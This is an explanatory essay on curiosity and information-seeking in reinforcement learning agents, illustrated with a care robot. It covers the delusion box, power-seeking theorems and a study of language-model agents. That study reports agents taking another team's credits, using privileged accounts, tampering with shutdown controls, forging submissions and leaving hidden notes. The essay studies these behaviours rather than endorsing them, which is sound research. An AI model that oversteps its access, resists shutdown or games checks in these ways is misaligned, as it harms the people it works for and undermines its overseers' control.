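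This guarantee makes the improvement in Wan and colleagues' tutors a little puzzling. If training always reached the best policy and the guarantee held exactly, a curiosity bonus could not have changed the final result. But training may stop well short of the best policy, and the guarantee may not hold exactly because conversations end, which leaves the final term of the bonus. Wan and colleagues favour the first explanation, that the bonus makes a good policy easier to learn.

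The bonus can also change how an agent behaves while it learns. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. An agent that starts with the potential added to those estimates makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the bonus.

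A care robot whose potential function is higher when it is more certain of the resident's location would therefore start training as if it had already learned that this certainty was worthwhile. It might check on her constantly until experience corrected its estimates. These checks would disturb no one in a simulator, but if the robot trained in her flat, she would have to live with them even though the final policy would not include them.

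Shaping also does not remove the incentive to gather information for the task. The bedroom camera helped the robot find the resident, so the best policy keeps the camera on, and a bonus that leaves that policy unchanged does not alter this. To keep the camera off, the designer has to change the best policy by including the resident's loss in the task reward or by removing the camera.

A penalty for intrusion should therefore not take the form of a potential. Suppose a designer sets the potential to −4 while the camera is on and 0 while it is off. Ignoring discounting, the robot loses 4 points when it switches the camera on and regains them when it switches it off, so it can film the resident for any length of time with no net penalty. With an ordinary penalty for using the camera, the robot would not regain the points by switching it off.

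## Agents for whom knowledge is the goal

A potential-based bonus can make an agent curious while it learns, but the task remains its goal. Some researchers have studied agents that have no task and seek knowledge for its own sake. People value knowledge in both ways. The blog post *maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts wanting the truth because it helps you make useful predictions with a child's love of dinosaurs.

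While an agent still has useful things to find out, its behaviour may not show whether it seeks knowledge as a final goal or as a means to complete its task. The difference appears once the task is done, because an agent whose final goal is knowledge keeps investigating until its reward for learning runs out. How long that takes depends on how the designer measures learning.

### Three measures of curiosity

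The simplest measure is prediction error. The agent predicts its next observation, and the worse the prediction, the higher the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this reward as

−log p(next observation | present observation, action).

One measure is again surprise, but now the agent tries to increase it. Another is novelty, which is higher in situations the agent has rarely met. For example, the reward for entering a room might be 1/N on the Nth visit. The third is information gain. The agent has beliefs about how its world works, such as what each switch in the flat does, and its reward is how much it learns about this from each observation.

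Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the score was not used in its training. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict, so it learned to avoid losing. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the simulator.

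Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers use new things to lead players towards the goal. New things in the resident's flat haven't been arranged to guide an agent in this way.

### The noisy television

Some things remain unpredictable however much an agent learns. Suppose a television in the kitchen switches at random between eight channels. Even with a perfect model of the television, a robot rewarded for surprise gets 3 bits of it from every switch, so it may get more reward by watching than by exploring the rest of the flat.

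Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward after long enough training.

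The problem is as old as the method. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, along with the first proposed solution, which was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a test grid in which half the cells show 200 fresh random bits on every visit, so even the best possible predictions there have an error of about 7.07. An agent rewarded for error would keep receiving about that much reward each time it visited one of these cells, while an agent rewarded for improvement would eventually receive none.

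Another solution is to ignore whatever has nothing to do with the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent can neither control nor be affected by. Its method measures prediction error only on features related to what the agent can influence. But this filter fails if the agent has the television's remote control, because its own actions then produce the noise. Novelty rewards can also fail, because an agent that counts images instead of rooms will hardly ever see the same screen of static twice, so it keeps earning rewards for watching.

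Information gain avoids the trap in theory because it separates two sources of surprise. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relation, which in words is

average surprise = the surprise that would remain if the agent knew the truth + expected information gain.

Suppose the television has only two channels. The robot assigns equal probability to the remote always changing the channel and to the remote picking a channel at random. The table shows what the robot can expect from its next press, in bits.

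| What has happened so far | Average surprise | Surprise that would remain | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| A press left the channel unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five presses all changed the channel | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the robot knows that the remote works at random. A reward for surprise is now at its highest and will stay there, while a reward for information gain has fallen to zero.

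Calculating information gain exactly requires a probability for every possible explanation, which is impractical for large neural networks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* therefore approximates information gain by learning progress. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the new error. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

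One test used a version of the car in the valley with an extra action that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of the possible combinations of position and speed the car visited.

| What earned the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
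| Novelty, measured by distance from remembered situations | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress performed best with noise, but it explored less than the other three without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was also small compared with the variation between its five runs. Another solution is a bounded potential that never falls, which limits the total reward an agent can get from watching noise.

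Rewarding information gain avoids the noisy-television problem only if the agent is learning about something fixed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent rewarded for learning the current state of a fair die gains ln 6 nats, or about 2.6 bits, from every throw. Each throw creates a new fact to learn. The resident's location also keeps changing, so she had the same effect as a noisy television on the robot rewarded for information gain. A robot rewarded for learning her habits would eventually lose interest in her, but only after it had learned them.

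### Ideal knowledge-seekers

The theory of knowledge as a final goal builds on AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can use it to prove results about agents that assume very little about their world.

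In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau replaced AIXI's reward with the goal of exploring its world completely. Such an agent needs no teacher to hand out rewards. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the formulas for this agent and its successor. Let w(ν) be the agent's belief in a hypothesis ν about its environment, and ν(e) the probability of observation e if that hypothesis is true. The agent's overall probability for e is

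ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), summed over the hypotheses.

The reward for Orseau's agent is −log ξ(e), or −ξ(e) in another version, where ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigned to the observation e. Researchers call the agent entropy-seeking because the average of −log ξ(e) is the entropy of its predictions. In a world without randomness, an observation is improbable only when the agent doesn't know enough to predict it, so seeking improbable observations leads the agent to learn. Randomness also makes observations improbable, so the agent can get stuck, and Orseau acknowledged in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that it may stare at a detuned television for ever.

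Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. The reward for their agent is the fall in the entropy of w, its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. The expected reward is

Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), where KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log [ν(e)/ξ(e)], summed over the observations.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far one hypothesis's predictions are from the agent's overall predictions. If all the hypotheses the agent still believes in make the same predictions about the static, every divergence is zero and the static has no value to the KL agent. In the remote-control example, the expected reward is the average surprise for the entropy-seeking agent and the expected information gain for the KL agent.

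Orseau and colleagues show that the KL agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

Aslanides and colleagues tried simplified versions of these agents in a small maze with a dispenser that paid out 75% of the time. None of these agents had any use for the payout. When the dispenser's position was the only thing they didn't know, the entropy-seeking agents found it and stayed, because nothing else in the maze was random. The KL agent had nothing left to learn and wandered.

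When the agents also had to learn the layout, the KL agent explored considerably more of the maze than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. The agents planned only six steps ahead, so these results illustrate the theory but don't show how well it would work in a complicated world.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), considered which agents would falsify their own observations if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors, which the agent can program to change its observations in any way. The care robot could do something similar by taping a photograph of the resident over its camera.

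| Agent's goal | What it would do with the box |
|---|---|
| Collect reward | Show itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Reach a target that it recognises from its observations | Show itself those observations |
| Predict its observations correctly | Show itself something easy to predict |
| Gain knowledge | Leave the box alone most of the time |

An agent that seeks reward will use a delusion box if it is confident enough that it has one. Rewards range from 0 to 1, p is the probability the agent gives to having the box, and r is the average reward it could earn without using the box if it has one. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent uses the box once p is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

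The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box because it wrote the program and knows what the program will show. Faked observations also hide the real ones, which could have ruled out some of its hypotheses. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He said knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

Ring and Orseau present these conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. The statement about knowledge assumes an ideal agent that already knows its true environment when it plans, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They used the entropy-seeking agent, which is safe from the box only because the box's programs contain no randomness. If the box had a random number generator, that agent could use it to feed itself random noise. Orseau accepted that this attraction to noise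 could be called self-delusion. The KL agent would not have this weakness.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own code. An agent that controls its own reward now has only its code to protect, and under some conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent behaves much as before, but more timidly.

Knowledge-seeking agents resist delusion, which gives them an advantage over the language models that became confident in wrong answers. But this resistance protects only the agent's data, and gives the agent no reason to avoid disturbing or harming what it studies. For example, the robot could most directly learn how the resident reacts to a fire alarm at night by setting one off.

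### Exploring until something breaks

Agents that seek reward also have to explore, and some mistakes can't be undone. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that strong asymptotic optimality, a common standard for exploring enough, is dangerous. An agent meets this standard if, in every computable environment, its expected reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current situation. Even an agent stuck in a pit can meet it, by doing as well as possible there.

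By the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event, such as the robot's destruction or the resident being badly burned, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would have at least some fixed probability of causing it. The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that the agent can't reach a state in which its reward stays near the maximum for ever.

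The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the robot stops putting metal in the microwave after n attempts. Some computable world is identical to the real one until the next attempt, then gives the maximum reward for ever. The robot's experience so far fits both worlds equally well. To be optimal in both, it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

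A similar theorem holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. The known agents that meet either standard keep trying everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false. Two of them explore the same way the KL agent does.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself because, they argue, anything able to act freely in the real world could do so. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program. Designers may want some other events to become inaccessible. A guard on the cooker, for example, may remove the robot's opportunities to burn the resident without removing any ability it needs. The theorem also sets no deadline for the event, and no practical system is optimal in every computable environment. Its main lesson is that designers should not aim for this standard where mistakes can be permanent.

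Much research avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues think this may have misled the field, and discuss two alternatives. The first is to let the agent stop exploring. In their example, a safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 at first, and may start to earn 1 at some unknown step or never do so. An agent like AIXI initially considers these equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, versus 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

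The second alternative, Mentee, is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, which can be a person or a program that the designers trust. The more information Mentee expects to gain from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple world with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

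Mentee's curiosity determines when it asks for help, and the mentor decides what is safe to try. Using information gain this way seems much safer than making it the agent's goal. But the guarantee is about reward, so it protects the resident only if the mentor explores carefully and the reward accounts for harm to her.

### Would a curious AI preserve humanity?

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan for a new AI company, xAI. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published on Astral Codex Ten. Musk said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

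1. Developers can give an AI the final goal of understanding the universe.
2. Such an AI would find people more interesting than anything it could replace them with.
3. It would preserve whatever it found most interesting.
4. If it preserved people, it would let them live well.

Musk also wanted to avoid the obvious alternative, programming the AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use and because he worried that an AI with a moral code could flip to the opposite one.

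Alexander doubts the first premise because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune would pass any test of curiosity. But its goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. The locked bedroom door is a smaller example of the same problem. If the AI's goal were instead to observe complexity, it might replace people with random noise, which is a version of the noisy television problem.

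The second and third premises depend on what "interesting" means, and none of the measures above supports Musk's argument. If it means prediction error, static is more interesting than people. If it means information gain about fixed facts, people are interesting only until the AI has worked out how they behave. As Cohen and colleagues note, an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn. Information about what people are doing at the moment never runs out, but rewarding an AI for gathering it would encourage constant surveillance, as it did in the flat.

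Alexander makes a similar point about interest fading. Scientists have built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, and once they found out, they went back to experiments in which rats drown.

The fourth premise seems the weakest. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. A curious AI might keep people in tanks, make half of them suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand and simulate the rest. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that even if an AI cared about truth above all else, keeping people happy, healthy and free would not be an efficient use of resources for producing truths.

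The best reply is that extinction is irreversible. An AI that doesn't yet know what it will want to learn has a reason to preserve a source of information it could never recreate, much as the KL agent avoids traps. People also keep producing new ideas, and they behave differently in tanks, so an AI that wanted to understand free societies would have to leave some of them alone. These are good reasons for a curious AI not to destroy humanity immediately, but it could act on them without keeping everyone alive or caring how anyone's life goes. The reasons also weaken if the AI can make detailed enough simulations.

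Alexander shares Musk's worry that giving AI exactly the values of one group today could prevent moral progress. He also thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI if it weren't the whole safety plan. But he would start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and could tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no such reason to stop. Alexander also sees little evidence that AIs flip to the opposite of what they were trained to do. If they did, a curious AI could also flip and prefer boring moon rocks to interesting people.

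By 2025, xAI had run into trouble with its less ambitious aim of building a truth-seeking chatbot, Grok. Its developers instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and planned to train new versions on data without the material thought to be responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will solve the underlying problem, because training an AI to seek truth does not reliably make it care about truth. The incident is direct evidence that developers struggle to give an AI the character they intend, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if curiosity were its final goal, since Grok was responding to an instruction.

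## Why seeking information can mean seeking resources

An AI that emptied the solar system to record the position of every atom would be gathering resources for the sake of knowledge. An agent with an ordinary task can have a milder version of the same incentive. The care robot finds the resident more reliably with more sensors, more computing power, access to more records or more time to look. If it can get these things, and the extra knowledge is worth more to it than what it gives up to get them, its best policy is to get them.

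The best-known general argument of this kind is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because almost any advanced system will have certain "drives", tendencies that it acts on unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to acquire resources. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he lists these resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

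*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that has a reason to break into computers for more computing power and to rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors. Omohundro adds that such systems will be motivated to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". The essay also suggests a partial limit. A rational agent moves resources between uses until an extra unit would do as much good in one as in any other, so it doesn't spend everything on books.

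### How many sensors are enough

Suppose the care robot starts with a 50/50 belief about the resident's room and earns 10 points for entering the right one. It can install sensors for 0.3 points each and follow the majority. Each sensor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. With three sensors, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

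| Sensors | Majority is right | Expected reward | After paying for the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.00 | 8.70 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 9.72 | **8.82** |
| 5 | 99.1% | 9.91 | 8.41 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 9.97 | 7.87 |

The robot should install three sensors. It has no reason to stop at two, because a second sensor can only agree with the first or bring the belief back to 50/50. The second and third sensors together raise the expected reward by 0.72 points, more than the 0.6 points deducted for installing them. The fourth and fifth would raise it by only 0.19 points for the same deduction. The robot would do better still if it could take readings one at a time, with 0.3 points deducted for each, and stop as soon as one room had two more readings in its favour than the other. It would then need about 2.4 readings and earn about 9.15 points on average.

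A larger stake justifies more sensors, but the number grows slowly. Each extra pair adds roughly a third as much accuracy as the pair before it, so the stake has to grow about threefold to justify one more pair. The best number of sensors is five at 100 points, nine at 1,000 and 23 at a million. A million points is 100,000 times the original stake, but it justifies fewer than eight times as many sensors.

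Lowering the penalty for each sensor has a larger effect. If the robot loses only 0.01 points for each phone, doorbell camera or smart speaker it connects to in the building, it uses seven of them, even at the original stake of 10. With no penalty, it connects to every available device, because each further pair makes it slightly more accurate. If the building has 25 devices, it uses all 25, although the last 22 add at most 0.28 points in total, because three sensors already earn 9.72 out of a possible 10. If each device's owner loses 0.3 points' worth of privacy, the neighbours lose 6.6 points from those 22 connections, and the robot's reward doesn't include that loss.

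Real sensors also tend to fail together. If on 2% of days the resident has a visitor whom every camera mistakes for her, adding cameras can't raise accuracy above 98%. The robot then has more reason to look for a different kind of evidence, such as her messages, than to add cameras. Diminishing returns from one source of information can therefore lead an agent to seek out others.

### Checking the paperclips for ever

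The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an agent that keeps checking its work after finishing its task. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, gives the agent the single goal of making ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, becoming more certain that there are ten is always better by its own measure than stopping. It may therefore turn most of the available resources into checking equipment. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

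A bounded reward doesn't prevent this. The agent can never earn more than the reward for ten paperclips, just as the care robot can never earn more than 10 points, but any remaining doubt leaves it something to gain. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude, in November 2026 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026). Minsky's argument still holds, because his machine had no other goal and nothing to lose by taking more.

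The word "always" in the paperclip example is accurate only if checking has no downside for the agent. The agent has no other use for metal, energy or machinery, so it loses nothing by using them up. If each recount carried even a small risk of bending a paperclip, the agent would stop once that risk outweighed the benefit of reducing its remaining doubt. It would also stop if people were likely to see it seizing factories and interfere in a way that threatened the paperclips, unless it was powerful enough to ignore them.

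A deadline also limits the problem. If the reward depends only on how many paperclips exist at noon, nothing the agent does in the afternoon can change it, though the agent might still gather too much equipment in the morning. A goal such as "bring the medicine as soon as possible, and be sure that she has it" sets no time for the agent to stop checking, and designers could easily write such a goal without noticing the omission.

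### Patience, repetition and the limits of thought

Agents that discount later rewards have less reason to delay a task to equip themselves. Two more sensors raise the robot's expected reward from 9 to 9.72, before subtracting what it pays for them. This gain justifies a delay of at most one step with a discount factor of 0.95, but up to 76 steps with a factor of 0.999.

Repeating the task has the opposite effect. If a sensor lasts a year and the robot brings the medicine every day, the robot gives up 0.3 points once for 365 uses. If future rewards aren't discounted, the best number of sensors rises from three to 13. Omohundro similarly argues that agents will try to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. A robot that will work for years has much more reason to acquire equipment than one that will work for a single evening, even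 if both get the same reward for each delivery.

Computing power is a less reliable source of knowledge than sensors. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself, and rejects Bostrom's scenario of runaway superintelligence on that ground. For example, once the care robot combines its three readings correctly, extra computing cannot make it right more than 97.2% of the time. The paper's argument is a good objection to the idea that an agent could gain unlimited knowledge about the world by reasoning alone. It is a weaker objection to the resource argument, because an agent that has extracted everything from its data has more reason to look for new data. It also has little force in mathematics, where a proof requires no new observations.

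Whether the agent can get the resources depends partly on its designers. A robot can calculate what money, a network connection or a key to the bedroom would be worth, even if its designers have given it no way to get them. But such restrictions only work if the agent can't get round them, and some agents have already gone beyond the access their developers gave them.

### Theorems about keeping options open

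These examples use particular goals, while *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, examines what follows if nothing is known about the goal. It defines an agent's power in a situation roughly as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The main results give conditions under which keeping more options open is best for most reward functions.

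Suppose a robot can shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in any of four rooms. The five outcomes are randomly assigned different rewards, and the robot cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Shutting down gets the highest reward in one-fifth of the possible assignments, so in the rest the robot should stay on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* traces this result to states that can lead only back to themselves. Agents tend to avoid such states because entering one rules out everything else, and many models represent shutdown as such a state.

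Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), labels as speculation the further claim that they would seek nearly all available resources. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They note that most real tasks are partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal.

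The theorems concern an agent that sees the full state and already has the best policy for its world. Such an agent has nothing to find out, so it has no use for another sensor, which could help an agent that sees only part of the state. The theorems can help explain why a robot would want a charged battery or a key, but explaining why seeking information leads to seeking resources requires a separate argument, like the one about sensors.

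Critics also question what follows from counting reward functions. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges two uses of instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with many different goals. Some use it to argue that AI systems will seek power, and some to argue that useful goals for which power is no help are hard to find. A designer doesn't draw the care robot's reward at random, and can include points for returning to its charger and switching off. Turner's thesis partly addresses this by extending the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible. How far the extension applies to a given robot still depends on which rewards its training could produce, and the theorems can't determine that.

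### Power as part of exploration

So far, resources have been a means to a task or to knowledge. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an agent's drive to explore can make power an end in itself. The argument uses empowerment, which is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's next few actions and the situation that results, or the largest number of bits that the outcome could reveal about what the agent did. If the care robot has keys to eight rooms and always ends up in the one it chooses, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it has a key to only one room and must go there, its empowerment is zero. A robot rewarded for empowerment would have an incentive to get the other seven keys even if the resident never used those rooms.

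Empowerment is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so designers use an approximation called variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, a relative of the ideal agent AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Their version of its objective includes a term that pulls its policy towards the best one. They show that the same term appears in variational empowerment:

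variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between the agent's policy and the best policy.

The gap is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each step. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment, so it seeks control partly out of curiosity and not only to secure later rewards. They argue that if two regions offered the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the one where it had more control.

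The last claim is true of an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus, but the equation doesn't seem to show that every ideal agent has such a bonus. When the gap reaches zero, the approximation equals the agent's true empowerment in its current situation, which may be low. A robot locked in a cupboard could learn the best policy available there and still have no empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi offer no experiments.

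Seeking empowerment also differs from seeking information. The KL agent gains nothing from control that doesn't help it learn, and in the TwoRoom experiments, agents with an empowerment reward didn't stop any of the moving dots. Still, the argument identifies a risk for designers who add an empowerment bonus to encourage exploration. A rule that stops the agent once more information no longer helps with the task wouldn't remove its incentive to collect keys.

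### What language-model agents took

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether current AI agents take resources or resist shutdown when doing so helps with ordinary work. They wanted to measure propensity, or what a model tends to do, rather than what it is capable of doing. Ten language models from seven developers worked in simulated offices by typing commands at a terminal. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions never suggested. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers used automatic checks of the files and services left at the end of each run to determine whether the agent had used the shortcut.

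Agents used it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The study's website, also called *Instrumental Choices*, gives the count for each task out of 240 runs.

| Task | Shortcut | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Take credits from another team without approval | 37 |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use a more privileged account | 4 |
| Validate a financial ledger | Draw on a restricted reserve so that the audit passes | 1 |
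| Continue a software rollout | Override maintenance controls | 19 |
| Finish an analysis on a machine due for removal | Tamper with the shutdown controls or forge the submission | 17 |
| Save a training run due to be cut off | Disable the cost and shutdown controls | 6 |
| Resolve support tickets | Leave hidden notes for future sessions | 2 |

The unwanted behaviour appeared in 42 of the 720 runs on the three resource tasks, or 5.8%. The rate was the same on the three tasks about interruption or shutdown. The shutdown figure is probably slightly too high, because a later review found three cases, all in the analysis task, where the agent had not taken a shortcut to finish the job. The shutdowns threatened a rollout, a training run or a rented machine, so these results are evidence of agents protecting unfinished work more than of a model preserving itself.

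Google's Gemini 3 Flash used shortcuts most often, in 17.3% of runs, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16.7%. Together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. Kimi K2.6 used shortcuts in 6.5% of runs. No other model exceeded 4.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used them.

Comparing the eight versions helps explain when agents took the shortcut. Each count below is out of 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts follow from the percentage differences they report.

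| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| Someone is monitoring the work | 6 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and nothing will carry over to a later session | 3 |
| The rules allow the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
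| The rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 37 |

When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2%). They had little to gain from it, since they completed nearly 99% of the tasks whenever the official route was open. When that route was blocked, finishing could depend on the shortcut, and the rate rose to 17.6%. When a permitted shortcut was useless, the number of cases fell from 17 to one, which also suggests that the agents took it because it helped.

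Calling the task critical made no difference, which fits the sensor calculation less well, because an agent that maximised expected reward should take more when success is worth more. Perhaps the wording changed nothing that the models had been trained to respond to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. In the 83 cases that the review supported, agents had usually tried the official route first (74 cases) and opened a document setting out the rules or limits (69 cases). For example, after an approved measure left a budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

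The study is only indirect evidence about information seeking. None of the tasks rewarded an agent for reducing its uncertainty, and the one about keeping knowledge for later produced just two cases. The analysis task comes closest, because agents could gain time on a machine to finish an investigation. The tasks were also short and had no real victims, so the rates don't predict how often agents would take resources in a real company.

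Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then repeated the blocked versions of three tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each cut this to four of 18. The first was a general reminder to report obstacles, the second was a specific rule in the instructions, and the third let the agent complete the task by filing a report that the official route was blocked. With the third change, the agent filed the report and left the resources alone in the other 14 runs. In one of the four shortcut runs, the agent also filed a report, but only after it had overridden the maintenance controls and finished the rollout.

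## Information about people: their private facts and their wishes

Information about people is easy to take without anyone noticing, because an agent can read a person's messages without removing them. If an agent takes computing credits from another team, that team runs short and somebody will probably notice. Information about people is also often useful, because much of what an assistant should do depends on who it is helping.

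The care robot could learn private facts about the resident, such as her illnesses or who visits her. It also needs to learn what she wants from it. According to a well-known argument, a robot that is unsure of her wishes has a reason to let her switch it off. Her wishes and private facts are hard to separate, because the messages that reveal one usually reveal the other.

### What makes looking intrusive

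A designer can penalise an agent for the burden its observation places on people, as with the bedroom camera. Intrusive sensing also violates people's expectations about privacy, which are harder to define because it may be fine to tell one person a fact and wrong to tell another.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed this in 2004 with her theory of contextual integrity. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) summarises it as the view that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. If the resident tells a nurse that she fell, the nurse may tell the resident's doctor. If the robot overhears and tells the resident's daughter, only the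 sender and the recipient have changed, but the resident may have good reason to object.

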